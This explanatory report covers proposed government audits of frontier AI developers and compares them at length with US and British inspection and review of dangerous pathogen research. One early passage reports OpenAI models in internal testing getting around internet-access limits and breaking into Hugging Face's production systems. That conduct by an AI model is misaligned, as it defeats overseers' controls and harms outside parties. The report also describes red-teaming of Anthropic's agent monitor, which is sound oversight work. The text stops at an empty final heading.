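# Government Audits of AI Research Labs: What They Would Examine and How They Compare with Oversight of Other Dangerous Research

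## What is a government audit of an AI lab, and why is it proposed?

A government audit of an AI lab checks whether the company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. The government either conducts this structured review itself or requires an outside party to conduct it. The labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the few other organizations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Most of what the public knows about the safety of these models comes from the companies that sell them. Several governments and legislatures are considering whether to require a second source of information, and some have begun to require one.

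Definitions of a frontier model vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for such checks, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws more often define it by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

### How a frontier developer works

Developers create a model through a training run, a computation that often lasts weeks or months in a large data center. The run adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well at predicting text and carrying out tasks. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so theft of the weights is one of the main risks a developer has to guard against. After the run, staff test the model, train it further to refuse dangerous requests, and decide whether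 to release it. Release usually means that customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the company's machines, though some developers publish the weights.

Developers use AI models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use as a developer's use of AI models in its own research, development and operations. Developers increasingly give their strongest models safety-critical work and parts of AI research. A model can therefore do damage before any customer has seen it, and a check that covered only released products would come too late. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

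A developer sets out how it will handle such risks in a safety framework, a written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe harms. Typically, the developer promises to have certain protections in place if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons, and pairs it with filters on the model's answers and controls against theft of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a published or announced framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Nvidia and the Korean firm Naver. Many of the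 measures are voluntary, and the field has no agreed method for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Audits, inspections, evaluations and licenses

Writers on AI policy use these four words loosely, and the differences matter.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might ask an unreleased model how to grow a dangerous virus and assess whether its answers would help a novice. An audit examines the company as well as the model, checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework and acted on the results. Anthropic, for instance, commits in its current policy to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures.

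An inspection is a visit by officials with legal power to enter, look at records and equipment, and question staff. US law provides for such inspections of banks and meat plants. Licensing makes an activity illegal until an official permits it. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of airliner until a regulator has certified the design. Under licensing, an AI developer would likewise need permission before a large training run or a release.

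Brundage and colleagues give the auditor two jobs: verifying particular claims, such as the amount of computation behind a model, and measuring the company's systems and practices against a standard. Without a standard, an auditor can establish only whether a company kept its own promises, and a company that promised little will pass easily. Anthropic's yearly review has this limit by design, since it covers procedure and not whether the outcome was safe.

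### Three arrangements

In the most direct arrangement, employees of a public agency would inspect offices and data centers, backed by law if a company refused. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls periodic or surprise visits to data centers, chip factories and chip stores the most straightforward means of verification, and the one with the strongest precedent, chiefly in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also notes that inspections take a great deal of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. Europe already has a public body for this role, the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on general-purpose models.

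A government could instead license private auditors and read their reports. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would create such licensed firms, called independent verification organizations. Brundage and colleagues also favor private auditors, because they doubt that governments alone can supply the expertise, staff and speed. They would put a supervisory body above the auditors, like the US board that oversees accounting firms. Illinois has partly adopted this approach with SB 315, a law that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party themselves every year to audit their compliance.

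Under the third arrangement, developers volunteer for government tests, as they do with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that CAISI and its British counterpart found before release and that developers then fixed. But testing models is only one part of an audit, and CAISI tests them only with the developers' consent. Hatheway objects that a review without consequences does not amount to oversight.

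Some of the deepest outside access to AI labs so far has not involved governments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment because the evaluator works inside the company with access much like an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more of these assessments. They show what an auditor might do inside a company, but do not establish who could send an auditor to a developer that refused.

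### From review boards to audit bills

Proposals for outside review of AI research predate most of the companies they would now cover. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Yampolskiy and a co-author suggested a board to examine AI projects, modeled on the boards that vet university research on human subjects. Projects it judged to be AGI research would face measures ranging from supervision to a ban. Posner wanted a federal board with power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. Wilson proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once an expert body found reasonable cause for concern. Shulman imagined machine inspectors that could see everything in a rival state's laboratories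 but would report only treaty violations, so that compliance could be checked without revealing other secrets.

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general but could not say which kind would work. They doubted it would come soon, because mainstream researchers did not take the danger seriously, and they warned that developers who saw the rules as a nuisance would follow only the letter of them. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) raised practical doubts about review boards. A board would have to judge correctly which projects were risky, a national board could not oversee work abroad, and any board could miss a secret project.

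These early schemes judged a project before it began, which made them closer to licensing than to auditing. Both ideas gained ground in 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what the labs should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that labs should undergo third-party audits of their models. The statement concerned models rather than whole companies and did not say that a government should be involved. *Taking control* (2023) went further and called for caps on computation and for developers to demonstrate safety before they undertake high-risk work, as other dangerous industries must. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* also lists licensing regimes among its policy proposals, alongside pauses in development and new international institutions.

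Legislators first passed milder laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic backed these laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers. Amodei now thinks disclosure is not enough. He wants mandatory third-party testing of models above a computation threshold, and he wants the government to have the power to block the release of models that fail.

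### The argument for audits

To judge whether a developer's safeguards work, an outsider needs to see how the company trained the model, which tests it ran and what went wrong. Little of that is public, and Brundage and colleagues hold that much of it should stay private. Developers withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, because those details would help anyone trying to do so. A full description of a safeguard would also help people break it.

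The public can't simply take a company's word that its model is safe, because the company is also racing to release it. This puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Advocates of audits want to solve this problem the way financial markets solve a similar one with company accounts, by having an independent expert examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

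After the first year of its safety framework, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. But Anthropic had found the lapses itself and chosen to disclose them, and readers could not check its judgment or know whether the list was complete.

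The argument for compulsory audits is based on competition between developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that if only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the burden and the public stays exposed to the rest. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 2026 policy, saying that it cannot commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, and that third parties with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement them.

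### The argument against

Audits take money and time. Charnock and colleagues want more of them, but accept that audits take up staff time and may slow other work and expose trade secrets to visitors. If an audit must be finished before a release, it can also delay the release.

An audit may also give people false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "checkbox exercise" and note that developers change their systems so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Government approval based on an outdated finding could be worse than no approval, because people would rely on it.

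Critics also object to the power that audits would give the state, because an official who can block a model can also punish a company or steer its research. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that regulation often ends up both burdensome and ineffective. He would let the government block a model only over four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and he would add protections against political favoritism. Others suspect the companies' motives. When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

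These objections conflict, because critics who fear false reassurance will ask for deeper audits with real penalties, which is what critics of state power least want.

### Why the comparison is with pathogens

Amodei compares today's models to aircraft and suggests that later ones may be more like nuclear material. AI research is more often compared with research on dangerous pathogens, and the two are fairly similar. In both fields, legitimate research can create the hazard, often before there is any product to regulate. The same work can help produce a cure or a weapon. Someone who steals a vial can grow more of the pathogen, much as someone who steals a copy of the weights has the whole model. An accident in one building can also harm people who have no connection to it.

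AI developers have also borrowed directly from biology. US biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with stricter rules at each level for handling more dangerous organisms. Anthropic's first safety framework set out similar AI Safety Levels, under which more capable models would require stricter safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* describes these levels as "modeled loosely" on the biosafety scale. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI policy institute, this was the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

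The borrowed scale doesn't fit AI perfectly, because a biologist usually knows which organism is involved before choosing the level of containment, whereas a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and may learn more after release. Anthropic still uses its levels to describe the protections around existing models. For future models, its 2026 policy describes fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" and instead calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This makes auditing harder, because an auditor has to judge whether the argument is good, while a biosafety inspector can check whether a required door seals. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what counts as a sound risk assessment.

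## How are laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens inspected?

In the United States, a laboratory may not work with anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or any of several dozen other listed pathogens and toxins until federal officials have inspected it and issued a certificate. The officials can inspect it again without warning and can stop the work. Two agencies share these powers in the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers threats to animals and crops. Congress ordered the program in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and it began in 2003.

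AI developers have mostly given outsiders access by agreement, whereas the Select Agent Program makes inspection a condition of doing research on dangerous pathogens.

### The list

Regulators call a listed pathogen or toxin a select agent. When APHIS decides what to list, it must by law consider how much harm the agent does, how it spreads, and how well drugs and vaccines work against it. Since 2018 it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hinder research on treatments more than the risk justifies. Some agents, including those that cause Ebola, smallpox and plague, are regulated more strictly as Tier 1 agents because they carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

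The law requires a review of the list every two years, but reviews can take much longer. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) proposed removing five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock. In March 2020, APHIS had first asked for comments on dropping them, and it issued the final rule in December 2024. Laboratories for which the CDC was the lead agency registered the *Brucella* species more often than any other agents. Many laboratories therefore had to meet the full registration requirements for more than four years after government reviewers had suggested dropping these organisms.

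### Registration and checks on staff

A university that wants to study the plague bacterium applies on a form that lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and every person who will have access. Officials then visit to check that the form is accurate and that the laboratory meets the rules before issuing a certificate. This can be slow. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the program had 15 applications under review that year, only three of them new. It approved seven, including one that had been waiting since 2019.

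The university must also name a responsible official, who has the authority to act for the institution and must ensure that it follows the rules and inspects itself every year. A laboratory without an approved official faces suspension until it has one.

Next, the FBI checks everyone on the access list by searching records electronically for facts that legally bar a person from access. A clearance lasts three years, and 8,902 people held one at the end of 2024. That year, the program refused access to 18 people because of the FBI's checks: seven were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and a court or similar body had found one mentally unfit. Four appealed unsuccessfully.

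A records search can reveal a felony conviction, but not whether a researcher with a clean record now intends harm. Institutions with Tier 1 agents therefore have to run their own program for judging whether staff are suitable.

The certificate covers particular agents, rooms and kinds of work. A few especially risky experiments need separate approval. The university must also have an amendment approved before it uses another room or changes the aim of a project. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, more than half of them changes to the description of the work. Inspectors therefore arrive with a fairly current account of what the laboratory says it is doing.

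The university also has to keep an inventory that records each sample's source, strain and arrival date. It needs the program's permission before sending a sample elsewhere. When a lead scientist leaves, someone has to audit everything that scientist held.

Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. One laboratory later found its missing material, and the program attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as a scientist using up a vial without updating the inventory. No laboratory reported a theft. But if a thief took only a trace from a vial to grow elsewhere, a later count of the vials would still match the records.

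### The inspection visit

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered. Universities made up 36% of them, state and local government bodies 29%, companies 17%, federal agencies 13% and private nonprofits 5%. The program carried out 196 inspections that year, so at least 34 institutions were not inspected.

Inspectors usually review the whole site every three years, when its registration is due for renewal. In between, they make shorter visits to the parts of a laboratory where they think problems are most likely, often to check whether it has fixed earlier faults. These shorter visits made up 141 of the 196 inspections. Inspectors may also visit when a laboratory adds rooms, and they inspect the eight institutions with maximum-containment laboratories under a separate category.

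Some inspections are announced and others are not, though the annual report does not give the proportions. Before an inspection, the program's online system can show a laboratory which items the inspectors will assess. This helps the laboratory get its paperwork in order but is less useful if the aim is to see an ordinary working day.

Inspectors use a standardized checklist, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins*. They check whether the building and its equipment would contain an organism. Air in a high-containment room has to flow inward so it doesn't carry germs into the corridor. The safety cabinets where staff open samples need working airflow and a valid certificate, and the exhaust filters and sterilizers have to work. For Tier 1 agents, inspectors also look for a working alarm and three physical barriers between an intruder and the samples.

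Inspectors also read records to learn things they can't see by walking through the building. These include the inventory, the training files, the visitor log, and the security and emergency plans. They look for evidence that the laboratory has held its yearly drills and that local emergency services know about the emergency plan. They also question staff, because a written procedure, such as one for removing contaminated gloves, is of little use if staff haven't learned it.

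Even with a checklist, inspectors decide a lot by their own judgment. When the CDC reviewed its half of the program in 2015, some laboratories said that inspectors' skills and approaches varied.

### Faults and penalties

The Federal Select Agent Program grades each fault by the danger it poses. The examples below come from its guide, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, which it last reviewed in 2020.

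| Grade | Meaning | In the laboratory | In the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely to be an immediate threat, but poor practice | Inadequate warning signs | Copying errors in the inventory |
| Moderate | Could become a threat | A false ceiling that an intruder could get past without special tools | Visitor log omits the escort's name |
| Serious | An immediate threat, or a sign of failure across the system | A select agent in an unregistered room | Inventory so inaccurate that nobody can account for the material |

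After a visit, the inspectors review their notes and documents, grade the faults, and consult the program's leaders and lawyers where a rule needs interpreting. They aim to send the final report within 30 business days. If they find an urgent danger, they tell the laboratory immediately and follow up in writing within 10 business days.

The Federal Select Agent Program sent 164 inspection reports in 2025, after an average of 19 business days, according to its own summary. It sent 88% of them within its target time, down from 100% in each of the previous three years. Nineteen of the 20 late reports were delayed because Congress had not passed a budget, which left the program with limited staff for 43 days that autumn. The program sent only two urgent notices that year.

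The laboratory then has to correct the faults and upload proof. If the faults are serious or recur, it has 30 days to resolve them, or it can agree to a longer corrective plan with deadlines and progress reports. Two institutions were on such plans in 2024.

The program can also impose harsher penalties. It can halt one scientist's work, close one room, or suspend the whole institution, which can then store its agents but not use them. In the worst cases it can revoke the registration. It can also refer a case to other federal offices for fines, or to the FBI if it suspects a crime. An institution risks suspension if, without a good reason, it refuses to let inspectors in.

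The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. It referred one institution for possible fines over its inventory and records, and notified the FBI of 14 security matters, including the nine reported losses. The program takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may be true, but penalties could also be rare because inspectors miss faults or prefer to negotiate. The annual report doesn't give the number or severity of the faults inspectors found, so outsiders have little basis for judging which explanation is right.

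### The Fort Detrick shutdown

In 2019 the CDC suspended the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the military's main laboratory for defense against biological weapons. It had about 900 staff, some of whom worked with Ebola virus and plague bacteria.

The trouble began in May 2018, when flooding from storms wrecked the plant that used steam to sterilize the laboratories' wastewater. Research stopped for months until the institute had a replacement system, which used chemicals instead and required staff to change some of their procedures inside the laboratories.

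CDC inspectors visited in June 2019 and found that staff were not following the new procedures consistently and that the chemical system had mechanical faults and leaks. They also recorded that a worker had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without the required breathing protection while colleagues were working on a monkey there. Someone had propped a door open while removing hazardous waste, and the inventory contained errors.

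In July the CDC ordered the institute to stop its work with select agents and suspended its registration. The institute said no dangerous material had been found outside authorized areas. The CDC at first declined to explain its decision in detail, citing national security. More of the findings became public that November, when local reporters obtained them. The CDC allowed some work to resume the same month and lifted the remaining restrictions in late March 2020.

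The case is good evidence that the program has real power. A civilian agency stopped work at a military laboratory because the laboratory's staff were not following their own procedures, even though no one was known to have been infected. An auditor who had read only the procedures would probably have missed this. The intervention halted or limited research on biological defense for about eight months, ending as COVID-19 was spreading through the United States.

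### Agents at unregistered sites

Inspectors visit registered laboratories. According to APHIS, the program has received at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that found select agents they were neither registered to hold nor exempt from registering. Often a scientist had left and nobody had taken charge of the samples. Some labels used outdated names for the organism, and some samples came from laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed.

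These are only the discoveries that someone recognized and reported. An institution has some reason not to report one, because doing so means admitting to a violation that can bring civil or criminal penalties.

For years laboratories often reported such finds on a form meant for thefts, losses and releases. In January 2024 APHIS proposed adding a requirement to report them to its regulations, and the two agencies planned a separate form. The CDC published a notice about that form on September 8, 2026, and took comments until November 9, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), by the training company Learn Laws. The notice repeats the 2024 proposal's figure of at least 100, which probably hasn't been updated since.

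Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories are a more routine gap in oversight. They can receive a select agent in a patient's sample without knowing it, and staff may handle it on an open bench before it is identified. These facilities don't have to register if they report the agent after identifying it and then destroy or transfer it.

The program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, 190 from unregistered sites and 83 from registered ones. A release means that an agent got out of its primary containment or exposed a worker, for example through a spill or a needle injury. None of the reported releases led to illness. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterward, 876 were at unregistered sites.

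Most of the reported exposures happened in places that the program does not routinely inspect. This doesn't prove that inspection makes a laboratory safer, since there are far more diagnostic laboratories than registered ones, and diagnostic laboratories don't choose what they are sent.

### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a foul smell and saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with thousands of vials of biological material and housing for about 1,000 mice. Some vials had labels such as "HIV" and "Malaria."

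The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had been selling COVID-19 tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted in scheme to sell millions of faulty COVID tests* (2026) traces the case to a customer's lawsuit against his company, which led to a court-ordered inspection of its building in nearby Fresno. Prosecutors say Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and renamed it to escape attention.

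The CDC identified HIV, dengue virus, malaria, hepatitis B and C, and the virus that causes COVID-19 among the materials, according to Newsweek. All of these can make people ill, but none is a select agent. A company could therefore keep them in a warehouse without registering with the program, and the program's inspectors would have had no reason to visit.

The CDC reported finding no evidence of select agents. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party criticized this conclusion in *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California* because the CDC had declined to test some samples, even after city officials offered to pay. The CDC disputed the committee's account.

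One of the committee's complaints is weak. It argued that the CDC should have tested the samples labeled COVID because SARS-CoV is a select agent, but SARS-CoV is the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, not COVID-19. The select agent list covers the COVID-19 virus only when someone has combined it with SARS-CoV.

A stronger complaint concerns a freezer labeled "Ebola" that the CDC's search missed and city officials found while clearing the building. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the CDC still saw no need to test what was in it. Ebola virus is a Tier 1 agent. The label may well have been wrong, but nobody can check because the city destroyed the contents.

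Federal agencies later concluded that the materials came from a failed attempt to manufacture COVID tests and posed no risk to humans. In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of fraud over the tests he sold and of lying to the Food and Drug Administration about his identity, but none of the convictions concerned the pathogens he kept. State officials did not remove the last materials from the building until November 2026, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

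Early in 2026, police and federal officials also searched a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu, where they suspected someone was running another laboratory in the garage. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that someone who had worked at the house tipped them off. Prosecutors have not charged Zhu over the house, and his lawyer denies that he was involved in any laboratory there.

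The authorities learned of these sites through a lawsuit, a bad smell and a tip, not through the program's inspections. More frequent inspections of the 230 registered institutions would not have found them.

### Inspection in Great Britain

Britain covers a wider range of organisms. Its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sorts microbes into four hazard groups. Employers must notify it before working for the first time with anything in the top three groups, which include HIV, the malaria parasite and the COVID-19 virus. A British company planning to work with the Reedley organisms would therefore have had a duty to notify the regulator, though it might not have complied.

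The rules are stricter when the hazard is greater. Laboratories need a license to work with certain animal pathogens, such as foot-and-mouth virus. Inspectors may enter a workplace at any reasonable time without an appointment. If they find a problem, they can order the employer to fix it by a set date or to stop the work at once. They can also prosecute.

Britain also changed who inspects its laboratories. Until 2008, the agriculture department both regulated laboratories that held dangerous animal viruses and paid for research at some of them. The Health and Safety Executive took over the inspections after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in 2007. The US program has not made the same separation. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run laboratories that work with select agents and also run the program that inspects such laboratories.

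## Who reviews a dangerous experiment before it begins?

An inspector can check whether a laboratory's filters work and its inventory is accurate, but other people decide whether a planned experiment should go ahead. In the United States, a biologist who wants to alter a dangerous organism may need approval from a committee at her university, from the agency funding the work and, for a few experiments, from the Select Agent Program. These reviewers ask different questions and have authority over different groups of researchers.

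### The biosafety committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced its rules on genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago. They require any institution that receives NIH money for such work to have a biosafety committee. According to the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*, the committee needs at least five members, and at least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The others can be colleagues of the scientist whose plans they review.

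The current NIH guidelines (2024) require the lead scientist to submit a signed document before genetically altering an organism that causes human disease. The document lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the organism that will receive it, any foreign protein that organism is meant to produce, and the containment the laboratory will use. The institution's biosafety committee must approve the risk assessment and the containment level before work starts. Its decision can depend on the procedure as well as the organism. For example, a laboratory can grow dengue virus at biosafety level 2, but the guidelines recommend a higher level for infecting animals with it.

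A committee can reject a plan or require changes to it, and at Iowa State University it can also require changes to operations that do not meet its conditions. A committee mainly considers whether the laboratory can do the experiment safely, and gives less attention to whether the result would be dangerous if someone else used it.

Some experiments also need approval from NIH. These include inserting the genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum, and giving a microbe resistance to a drug that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control. NIH has to publish a drug-resistance proposal of this kind for at least 15 days of public comment before its director decides. Scientists can start some low-risk experiments at the same time as they notify the committee, and others are exempt.

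The guidelines cover only genetic engineering, so they do not require a committee to review work with an unmodified strain of tuberculosis. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. A single committee member could approve some lower-risk work, and institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). The comment period closed on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

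### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Some research is dangerous even if nothing leaks from the lab. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but others could use its results to cause harm. For example, a paper showing how a virus evades a vaccine helps people design a better vaccine, but it could also help someone defeat the current one.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens one it already has. Much of it is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The controversy is about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. Supporters say this work helps the world prepare for outbreaks, while opponents fear that the altered organism will escape or that someone will copy it.

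The US government therefore added a review by the agencies that fund research. A 2024 policy combined several earlier ones and covered both dual-use research of concern and experiments that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. It relied mainly on lists of organisms, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

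In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, suspend projects that might fit that description, and replace the 2024 policy. Agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

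The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on July 20, 2026. It applies to any biological agent, whether or not the agent is on a list. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
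- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses.

Research less likely to produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding after a review. The scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy. If it may, she and a panel at her institution weigh its risks and benefits. The panel has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. Unlike a biosafety committee, it need not include anyone from the local community.

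If the agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and the panel write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from producing a banned outcome. A new federal body reviews both, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides. The policy describes this body as an independent third party, but it is less independent of the government than of the scientist, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside other experts.

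The federal body may also check up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say that the policy does not apply to them. Without such checks, a scientist could avoid review just by making that statement. If a statement is deliberately false, the institution can lose its federal research money and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

The hardest judgment is how likely a bad outcome has to be before the policy restricts an experiment. A "substantial risk" rules out funding and a "non-trivial likelihood" leads to review, but the policy doesn't quantify either phrase, so two competent reviewers could easily disagree about the same experiment. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity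 specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further and said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

The new review may not yet be working. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and create the review body. The policy gave them until October 18 to create the body and until November 17 to issue guidance, although another passage allows them until January 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's expected start date. As of early December, it is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. Until the guidance and the review body are in place, scientists cannot get suspended projects approved, even if a reviewer would consider the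 work safe.

Congress has considered a stronger reviewer. The Risky Research Review Act would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, separate from the agencies that fund research. According to EIN Presswire's summary of the 2024 version, *S. 4667, Risky Research Review Act*, the president would appoint the board's members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would have 120 days to decide whether a proposal was high-risk and what controls it needed. It could also suspend money that agencies had already awarded.

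A Senate committee approved the current version of the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). It reached the Senate's calendar that September, and FastDemocracy's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) lists no floor vote. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### Experiments that need approval whoever pays

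The Select Agent Program has its own short list of experiments that nobody may do without federal approval. eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, from the online edition of US regulations, describes three kinds:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control
- making DNA that contains the genes for the most lethal listed toxins
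- combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with virulence genes from the 2003 SARS virus, or the reverse

The scientist sends a written request with supporting evidence and receives a written decision. Officials can attach conditions to an approval and later withdraw it. It is also illegal to possess the products of an unapproved experiment.

Prior review in biology can stop experiments, at least when the proposal describes a property that the rules already treat as dangerous. From 2006 through 2013, the CDC received 618 requests about experiments that might need approval. Of the 91 that did need it, the CDC approved 31, all involving toxins, and turned down 60, all of them plans to make select agents resistant to drugs.

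### The gap left by private money

Most of these controls are conditions on public funding, so how much review an experiment gets depends on who employs the scientist and who pays for the work, as well as on how dangerous the experiment is.

| | Federally funded project | Private project at a university with federal life-science funding | Company with no federal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | Required for genetic engineering if the institution has NIH funding for it | Required on the same terms | Voluntary |
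| July 2026 policy | Ban or federal review | University must look for risky work and report it yearly | Voluntary |
| Approval of restricted experiments | Required | Required | Required |

The middle column shows that funding conditions can cover privately funded work. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* applies the guidelines to every genetic engineering project at an organization that receives NIH support for such work, even when a private donor pays for the project. The July 2026 policy requires a university with federal life-science money to identify and report privately funded gain-of-function work, but only encourages the university to stop such work when it is dangerous.

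A company that takes no federal money could try to make an unlisted respiratory virus spread more easily without asking any of these reviewers. The policy warns that such a company could harm its chances of later federal funding, but that is a weak deterrent for a company that does not want any. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that an interagency group had yet to explore options for privately funded work. The Risky Research Review Act would not close this gap either, because its board would review only federal funding.

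### Computer models of biology

The July policy also largely exempts work done only on a computer. The ban doesn't cover a scientist who uses software to design a new virus, or who builds that software, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but monitoring a field is a much weaker check than reviewing each project.

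This approach makes sense if the danger begins in the laboratory, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But someone can copy the design, or the model that produced it, and use it in a laboratory that no reviewer knows about. One later safeguard is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. From July 2027, scientists with federal funding will have to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. That rule also depends on public money. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory.

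### Review before a training run

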